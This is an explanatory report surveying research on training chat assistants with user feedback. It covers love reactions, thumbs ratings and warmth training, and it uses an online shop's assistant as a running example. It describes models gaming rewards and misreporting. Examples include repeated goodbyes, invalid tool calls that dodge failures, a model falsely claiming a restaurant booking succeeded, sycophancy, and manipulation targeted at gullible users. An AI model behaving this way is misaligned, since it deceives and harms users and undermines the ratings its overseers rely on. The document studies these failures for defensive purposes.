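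In a side experiment on a public dataset from Anthropic, a reward model trained on separate good and bad replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on preference pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is useful for the shop because its customers each react to a single reply, but the shop has far fewer examples, and all of them are praised replies.

### Mixing love with helpfulness and safety

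Han and colleagues then trained Llama 3 70B using P[Love] and two other reward models. One predicted which replies trained raters would find more helpful, and the other penalised harmful replies. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. In simplified form, the goal was to maximise

$$0.7\,H(\theta)+0.3\,S(\theta)+w\,L(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

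$H$, $S$ and $L$ are the average helpfulness, safety and love scores, each measured on its own set of prompts. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The weight $w$ was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one.

| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
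| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |

For the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts per million replies rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.7% to 18.7% with the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% with the aggressive one. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

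Han and colleagues' results show losses in both helpfulness and safety, although their introduction says the model maintained both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained so that the chance of raters preferring reply $a$ to reply $b$ is $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $r$ is each reply's score. The aggressive version's average loss was 0.25, and by that rule a reply scoring 0.25 lower would win 44% of comparisons instead of 50%. The moderate version's loss of 0.07 corresponds to 48%.

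The increase in safety violations is less certain, because the researchers give no margins of error for it. They measured it on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower.

Training for love reactions mainly changed the assistant's tone. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

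### How goodbyes became a target

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. Replies from both trained versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the baseline's.

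Some of the goodbyes made no sense. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. In another example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and its follow-up questions had dropped by about as much as the aggressive version's. A company that read only a few chats could easily miss changes like these.

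Goodbyes did correlate with hearts. For example, a user gets what they wanted and thanks the assistant, the assistant says goodbye, and the user leaves a heart. The goodbye is a sign that the conversation went well, but it needn't be the reason for the heart.

Suppose 20% of the shop's customers are ready to leave at any moment. Whatever the assistant writes, 3% of these customers give a heart, compared with 1% of the others. The assistant says goodbye to half of the customers who are ready to leave and to 1% of the rest. Then 93% of its goodbyes go to customers who are ready to leave, and 2.9% get a heart, about twice the average of 1.4%. If the assistant said goodbye to everyone, it would still get hearts from 1.4% of customers, and it would dismiss the 80% who still needed help.

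The error comes from using the first of these formulas where the second applies:

$$P_{\text{old chats}}(k\mid y)=\sum_z P(k\mid y,z)\,P(z\mid y)$$

$$P_{\text{after training}}(k\mid y)=\sum_z P(k\mid y,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $k$ is the event that the customer leaves a heart, $y$ is the reply and $z$ is whether the customer is ready to leave. In the old chats, a goodbye was good evidence that the customer was ready, so $P(z\mid y)$ was 93%. If training makes the assistant say goodbye to everyone, a goodbye is no longer evidence that the customer is ready, and $P(z\mid y)$ falls to the base rate of 20%.

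P[Love] also takes the earlier conversation as input, which should help it detect when a user is ready to leave. But if an assistant rarely says goodbye too early, there are few examples of how users react when it does. Consistent with this, the repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear or contained no clear instruction.

The word "bye" can't explain most of the extra hearts. Even if using it doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, its rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase the heart rate by only about 2%. The warmer tone and goodbyes without that word probably account for much of the rest.

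Part of the gain could also come from how Meta counted hearts. The live test measured hearts per message, so a chat with one heart in ten messages has a rate of 10%. If the assistant ends the same chat after eight messages, that one heart gives a rate of 12.5%. Han and colleagues don't report whether conversations became shorter, or whether users of the trained versions were more likely to return.

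*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related problem with live tests. A model can raise its average score by getting users to send requests it handles well, without answering any particular request better. If the shop's assistant turned away customers with refund disputes, more of its remaining chats would be about sizes and deliveries, and its average rating could rise.

### Making helpfulness a condition

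Han and colleagues suggest optimising for love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to rate a goodbye as helpful when a user is ready to leave, but not repeated goodbyes. They left this for future work, and no one seems to have published a test of it on love reactions.

A weighted sum lets warmth make up for poor help. Suppose the shop gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and love a weight of 0.3. When the woman writes about her torn coat, a reply asking for a photo scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for love, for a total of 0.59. A warm goodbye scores 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.62, so training favours the goodbye. One way to impose the condition is

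$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_L(x,y)&\text{if } r_H(x,y)\ge\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_L$ and $r_H$ are the love and helpfulness scores and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable helpfulness. With $\tau=0.7$, the request for a photo scores 0.1 and the goodbye scores nothing.

Meta's setup only loosely matched this weighted sum, because each reward model had its own prompts. The helpfulness model apparently didn't score replies to the prompts used for love. To use the condition, a company would have to score every reply with both models.

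*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the nearest test, in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on maths with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. In the paper's example, adding the rewards together led to a short, wrong answer, while rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct led to a short, correct one. The proposed explanation is that a sum gives equal credit for brevity and correctness, although brevity is much easier to achieve. Sounding warm is probably also easier than settling a dispute.

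A helpfulness score only predicts what people would prefer, whereas software can check a maths answer with certainty. Training could lead the assistant to write replies that the helpfulness model scores too highly, just as it led the assistant to write goodbyes that P[Love] scores too highly. The shop might do better with a condition that staff can check, such as whether the assistant applied the refund policy correctly.

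*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes a penalty for reward hacking that adjusts automatically. The developer sets a ceiling on how much reward may come from hacking, and the penalty grows when the model exceeds the ceiling and shrinks when it drops back below. The shop could set such a limit on goodbyes during unresolved disputes, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

### Companies that keep retraining

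Another Meta team had similar trouble with user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained reward models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation, but concluded that these models were too easy to exploit to use as direct training targets.

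Thumbs-ups had the same problem as hearts, because users tended to give them at the end of a chat, when flattery and good-night wishes are common. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the clarifying questions before it. The reward model therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions, even where a question was needed.

The team caught a failure in its twelfth version. The reward model based on user chats scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. The reward model based on internal chats did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped.

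Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two scores, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. They use predictions of user reactions only to help choose replies for the model to imitate. But they measured success by engagement, so a version that kept people talking by flattering them might have passed.

They also found that correcting the score may not be enough. They removed emojis from the text that the reward model read, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier replies in the training conversations. If the shop's training chats were full of needless goodbyes, the assistant might keep producing them after the shop stopped rewarding them.

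Cursor, which makes software for programmers, retrains much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of Composer, its coding assistant, every five hours. The reward comes from what users do, such as whether they keep the assistant's changes to their code. In a live test, the share of changes that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

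Composer also learned two ways to avoid low scores. One was to issue invalid commands to its tools, such as the one that reads files, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so they never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. A shop that trains its assistant only on chats with feedback has a similar gap, because the assistant isn't penalised when it drives a customer away without a comment.

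Composer's other way of gaming the reward was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less code, and changed the reward. Training on love reactions had the opposite effect on Meta's assistant, which asked fewer follow-up questions. A shop should therefore track how often its assistant asks questions, refuses requests and ends chats, as well as how customers rate it.

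Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to hide, because those users are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for code, which either works or doesn't, than for customer service, where a customer who gets a friendly goodbye instead of an answer may just leave.

Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward works indefinitely, because a more capable model finds more ways to exploit it. On coding tasks scored by automated tests, the team added checks on task quality and on how the model reached its solution. The share of tasks the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Training on user feedback raised the model's score on a private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points, but outsiders can't check that result.

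Slingshot AI tried to catch such problems before release. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work on Ash, the company's mental-health chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict many kinds of user behaviour, including agreement, appreciation, insight and whether the user returned, then tried different mixtures of these signals on simulated users.

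Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the researchers got from their chosen mixture of 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpret as holding back rather than feeling better. The mixture increased appreciation without significantly changing distress. In a live test with about 6,700 users per version, the mixture raised the share who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. The test didn't measure whether users' mental health improved.

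Zhu and colleagues also found that a chatbot could get a good predicted score while giving useless replies. One training method raised predicted return visits by 7 percentage points while the chatbot's replies collapsed into a repeated filler token, which the researchers discovered by reading the simulated chats. As with Gemma, preference pairs worked better than imitation. Training on pairs with DPO raised predicted return visits by 5.7 points, while imitating the best replies raised them by only 0.6. The researchers chose the weights for their mixture by hand and mention a firm limit on harmful side effects only as a possible next step.

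An online shop could train its assistant on purchases instead of praise. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training deployed shopping assistants on sessions that ended in a purchase, with the item bought as the reward signal. A friendly goodbye is less likely to earn a purchase than a love reaction, but the session in which the assistant sold the torn coat would still count as a success. Refund disputes rarely end in a purchase, so this method would leave out most of the conversations in which the shop's assistant turns hostile.

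## ChatGPT's flattering update, and the cost of training for warmth

In April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update resembled the shop's remedy in using customers' approval to change a model already in service, but GPT-4o hadn't been hostile, and OpenAI used disapproval as well as praise.

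This side effect may occur without ratings. Researchers at Oxford trained models to sound warmer without user feedback, and the models made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with false beliefs.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, as well as flattering them.

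By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every chat, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week.

Before its release, the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in a live trial and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an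 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testers had no explicit instructions to look for it.

Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The live trial was a weak check because training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, and the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and preferences between pairs of replies. A higher score could mean better replies or more flattery. Meta's trial of love reactions had the same weakness. Average scores can also hide deception when a model deceives only the few users who are easily won over.

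### What OpenAI suspected

OpenAI is sure of the dates, the test results and its reasons for the release, but much less sure why the model became sycophantic.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

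In an early assessment, OpenAI said each change may have contributed to the problem. It believed that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said the thumbs ratings likely made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

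OpenAI does not give the weight of the thumbs reward in either account, or compare the update with a version trained without it, which would be the most direct test of whether the ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI is more direct about the cause in the shorter account, where it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes teaching models with thumbs ratings as a normal practice there, so it had apparently used them before without such an obvious problem.

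### How harmless changes can add up

A simple model shows how several changes could each pass a test and still fail together. Suppose the developer gives a share $w$ of the total weight to the thumbs reward and the rest to the main one:

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

A customer shrinks a coat in a hot wash and insists that it was faulty. The main reward scores a polite correction at 0.8 and agreement at 0.6. The thumbs reward scores the correction at 0.3 and agreement at 0.9, because customers like agreement. If the thumbs reward has a share $w$ of the total weight and the main reward has the rest, the correction leads by $0.2-0.8w$. This lead disappears when $w$ reaches a quarter.

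The table uses the earlier formula for the optimal model, which multiplies a reply's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. It assumes that the original model corrects the customer half the time and that $\beta$ is 0.05.

| Weight on thumbs | Correction's lead | Model agrees with the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.20 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 31% |
| 30% | −0.04 | 69% |

Suppose three changes each moved 10% of the weight towards something that favoured agreement. A model tested with only one of them would agree 8% of the time, but a model with all three would agree 69% of the time. The scores are invented, and OpenAI doesn't explain how memory or newer data could weaken a reward, but the example fits its description of changes that looked good individually and caused problems together. A shop that adds kind comments to an assistant's training should test the final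 version with all the other changes included.

### What OpenAI promised, and what users wanted

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when live trials looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let people choose from several default personalities. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of withdrawing the update, before it could know how well they would work.

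Users' affection for GPT-4o continued to complicate OpenAI's decisions. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so intensely that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within about 24 hours, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 13*. GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026 caused another backlash. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so these users weren't defending it. But a company that collects kind comments will hear a lot from its most attached customers, and their affection may be weak evidence of how the model treats everyone else.

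### Agreeable falsehoods in 2023

About a year and a half before the update, Sharma and colleagues found that raters and reward models sometimes rank a pleasing falsehood above the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write persuasive replies agreeing with the misconceptions, and compared these replies with plain corrections and with corrections that explained why the user was wrong.

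The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored a response that agreed with a user's misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up. They also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and users who did might have been less likely to prefer the correction.

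The researchers made the test deliberately hard by selecting each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts, and the models are old. Still, a shop can use the gap between the two kinds of correction. If its assistant has to refuse a refund, a reply that explains the reason is more likely to get a good rating than a bare refusal.

Sharma and colleagues also found that training on ratings affected different kinds of sycophancy differently. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 began to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among replies from an earlier Claude, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so it probably came partly from earlier training on text written by people and models.

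### Training for warmth alone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026) tested whether a warm style is enough to cause such problems by training models on replies that differed from the originals mainly in tone. They used 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies, sampled equally across several kinds of request, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice.

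GPT-4o rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. Its instructions were to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", acknowledge and validate feelings, offer reassurance and use "we". The full instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

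They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. All five took the same four tests, writing free-text answers that GPT-4o marked. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models did worse on every test:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
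| --- | --- |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The researchers estimate an average increase of 7.43 points across tests and models. The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models reject the idea, but a warm model might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

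Some accounts of the study make the effect sound larger. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the averages for the four tests. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Percentage points and per cent are different measures, since a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points but becomes 33% less accurate.

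### False beliefs and sadness

The researchers also added a sentence to each question. The added sentence expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model, the importance of the answer or a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
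| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief, an increase of 11 percentage points, and the effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. Their error rate also rose by about 7 points when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 points of the increase depend on the user having expressed one.

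Anger didn't significantly change the gap. Customers in the shop's refund disputes are often angry, but some are sad. A customer who writes that the torn coat was a present from her late mother might be more likely to get a false promise of a refund from an assistant trained for warmth.

The Oxford experiment involved neither user ratings nor a hostile model, so it resembles the shop's remedy only if the praised replies are warmer than the assistant's other replies, which seems likely. It also tested general knowledge, and nobody has measured whether a warm assistant misstates a shop's refund policy.

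### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general loss of ability or safety training is unlikely to explain the extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

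In the most informative control, called cold fine-tuning, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested.

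According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors GPT-4o introduced while warming the text would therefore probably have remained in the cold replies too, so such errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

But the cold control can't show how a model would change if it trained on the same conversations in their original tone. Suppose that training on these conversations changes the error rate by $d$, whatever the tone, and that each tone adds its own effect $t$:

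$$\Delta_{\text{warm}}=d+t_{\text{warm}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{cold}}=d+t_{\text{cold}}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $d$, so the comparison is good evidence that tone matters, but it doesn't show that $d$ is zero. If the training itself adds 6 points of error and a terse style removes 6, the cold model will look unharmed. To measure $d$, the researchers would have needed a third version trained on the original replies.

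Other traits also varied along with warmth. The instruction to validate users' feelings could have directly increased agreement with users, and the cold replies differed from the warm ones in directness as well as friendliness.

The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it. Errors rose less consistently than with training, but by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B when users expressed false beliefs. If kind comments pasted into the context make the shop's assistant warmer, they could also lead it to make more errors.

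### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a model can be trained to be both warm and accurate. They suggest rewarding both at once, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found critical chatbot replies the least warm, but stronger validation didn't keep making replies seem warmer, except in conflicts in personal relationships, where warmth rose again for the most sycophantic replies. A shop might therefore get most of the benefit of seeming warm from ordinary courtesy. However, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds that people associate excitement, one part of sycophancy, with positive qualities, and warns that whatever makes a model seem understanding may also make it sycophantic.

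The most direct challenge to the Oxford study comes from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They included the missing control. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies. They trained other copies on replies rewritten with Oxford's warm instructions. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on the tests that both studies used changed as follows:

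| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the tests, which were mostly short factual questions. In the notation above, $d$ was large and warmth added almost nothing to it.

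Oxford's cold models, by contrast, were trained on conversations from the same source and lost little or no accuracy. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Shi and colleagues trained much smaller models than Oxford did in its cold experiment, and used about ten times as many conversations. They also used multiple-choice questions for two of the three tests, while Oxford marked free-text answers. The cold models' terse style may also have hidden some loss of accuracy. The safest reading is that fine-tuning on general chats can reduce accuracy by itself, and that warmth can add to the loss in some models.

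Shi and colleagues' results do little to challenge the finding about false beliefs. In their sycophancy test, models chose between two answers, and the original models chose the non-sycophantic one only 4% to 6% of the time. Those models had so little room to get worse that the test could hardly show whether warmth increased sycophancy.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on warm replies to 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. No model lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This supports the idea that warmth and accuracy can be trained together, although most of the examples came from the training sections of the same datasets as the tests, so the models had trained on questions similar to those in the tests.

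The warm version still reduced honesty. Scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, with direct replies for maths, firm ones for sycophantic prompts and warm ones for emotional support, scores fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but it still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time.

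Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding empathy directly, which is closer to using praise as a training score. In a single run with one small model, empathy improved but factual recall and honesty got worse. The reward also included terms for length and response quality, but these didn't prevent the losses.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the cause in the model's activations, comparing the direction that corresponds to warmth with the one that corresponds to complying with harmful requests. If the angle between them is $\theta$, a shift of size $\delta$ towards warmth changes compliance by $\delta\cos\theta$, so perpendicular directions would allow a model to become warmer without complying more. But ordinary warmth training moved the directions closer to perpendicular and still made the models less safe. The paper calls this evidence exploratory,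 and Oxford's warm models didn't refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Keeping warmth where it belongs

It seems sensible for the shop to match tone to the task, training for warmth in refund disputes but not in answers about sizes. Prompting the model to vary its tone may also work. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0% when it was instructed to be warm everywhere. When instructed to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it scored higher than with any other prompt they tried.

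But a style rewarded in one setting may spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, using a reward that turned out to favour metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only to that personality, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

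OpenAI doesn't say that user ratings caused the habit. The case is relevant because OpenAI thinks that reusing rewarded, model-written replies as training data strengthened it. The company found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the new model mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

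A shop that collects praised replies and trains on them every month would create a similar loop. If the praised replies contain a little more flattery than the rest, the next model will write more of it, and customers will have more flattering replies to praise. Including the same set of staff-written replies in each round of training would slow this down. So would testing each new version on questions from customers who are mistaken, such as one who believes he has 60 days to return a coat when the policy allows 30.

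## Simulated users who can be won over

Some users give good ratings to replies that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to lie, flatter and encourage dangerous choices. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies, a model learned to give such replies to those users and behave normally with the rest.

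Like the shop's remedy, the method trains the model on the best-rated conversations. But here the models started out polite, other language models played the users, and most versions also trained on the worst-rated conversations.

### The training loop

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talks with simulated users, starting from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.
2. A second language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
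3. The software keeps the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.
4. It trains the model on both sets, and the updated model starts the next round.

The training method was KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the two psychologists' theory that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. For each reply, let $r=\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ measure how much training has changed its probability. KTO maximises the average of

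$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))&\text{if the reply is marked good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))&\text{if it is marked bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the new model and the original, and the developer chooses the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. A good reply adds more value as its probability rises relative to the reference point, while a bad reply adds more value as its probability falls. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need pairs of replies.

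Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even with up to 90% fewer good examples. The shop has the opposite shortage, with thousands of praised replies and almost no bad ones. The researchers also tried putting a label for good or bad in front of each training reply, similar to the "kind comment follows" label suggested for the shop. This method did no better than DPO at any size, and significantly worse on models with 13 billion parameters or more.

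### A table at Skyline Vista

In one scenario, the assistant tries to make bookings with a software tool that always fails. A user asks for a table for two at a rooftop restaurant, Skyline Vista, to celebrate an anniversary. The tool returns a message, which the user can't see, saying that the reservation system is down and instructing the assistant not to give false information.

Before training, Llama 3 8B usually mentioned such errors, and the simulated users marked it down for them. After training, it told the couple that it had booked their table for Friday at 7:30 pm. In other conversations it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the user might not want the booking after all.

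In each of the other three scenarios, the model could please users in a different way. In the therapy scenario, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. In the advice scenario, they were undecided about a risky step, such as skipping medication after a transplant, and those who took it enjoyed it. In the political scenario, they hinted at their views and asked for the model's opinion. The table shows the average ratings simulated users gave when all of them rewarded bad conduct.

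| Scenario | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four scenarios within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued, although a company that looked only at the ratings would have judged the training successful in each one.

The harm also spread between scenarios. The model trained on the advice scenario, which involves no bookings, consistently lied about bookings, and its average rating in the booking scenario rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

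### Two users in a hundred

In the booking scenario, every user is easy to deceive because nobody can see the error. In the therapy scenario, many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into "gameable" ones, who reward harmful encouragement, and others, who reward good advice. A short profile in the model's context described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

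When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the model learned to tailor its replies to each user's profile. One user was a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as open to feedback, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When it described him as believing everything the chatbot told him, the model told him to yell more and wrote that his wife should be more submissive. The second reply flatters the user while being hostile to other people, so a shop that counted only insults to customers would miss it.

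An earlier version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reports that the effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users fell. The researchers' blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, because a large company would have plenty of examples to train on even if such users were rare.

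Average ratings would not have revealed the targeting. In the run where 2% of users were gameable, those users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and the other users' rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The overall average, weighted by each group's share, rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, which looks like a modest improvement for everyone.

The model's good behaviour towards other users depended on telling the groups apart. When it trained on gameable users alone, independent users' ratings fell from 6.8 to 1.4. Indulging a user therefore gained about 4.3 points if the user was gameable and lost about 5.4 if not. If $p$ is the probability that a user is gameable, indulgence raises the expected rating when

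$$4.3\,p>5.4\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be roughly 60 times as common among them as among everyone else to push $p$ that high. If half are gameable, a clue that is 1.25 times as common is enough.

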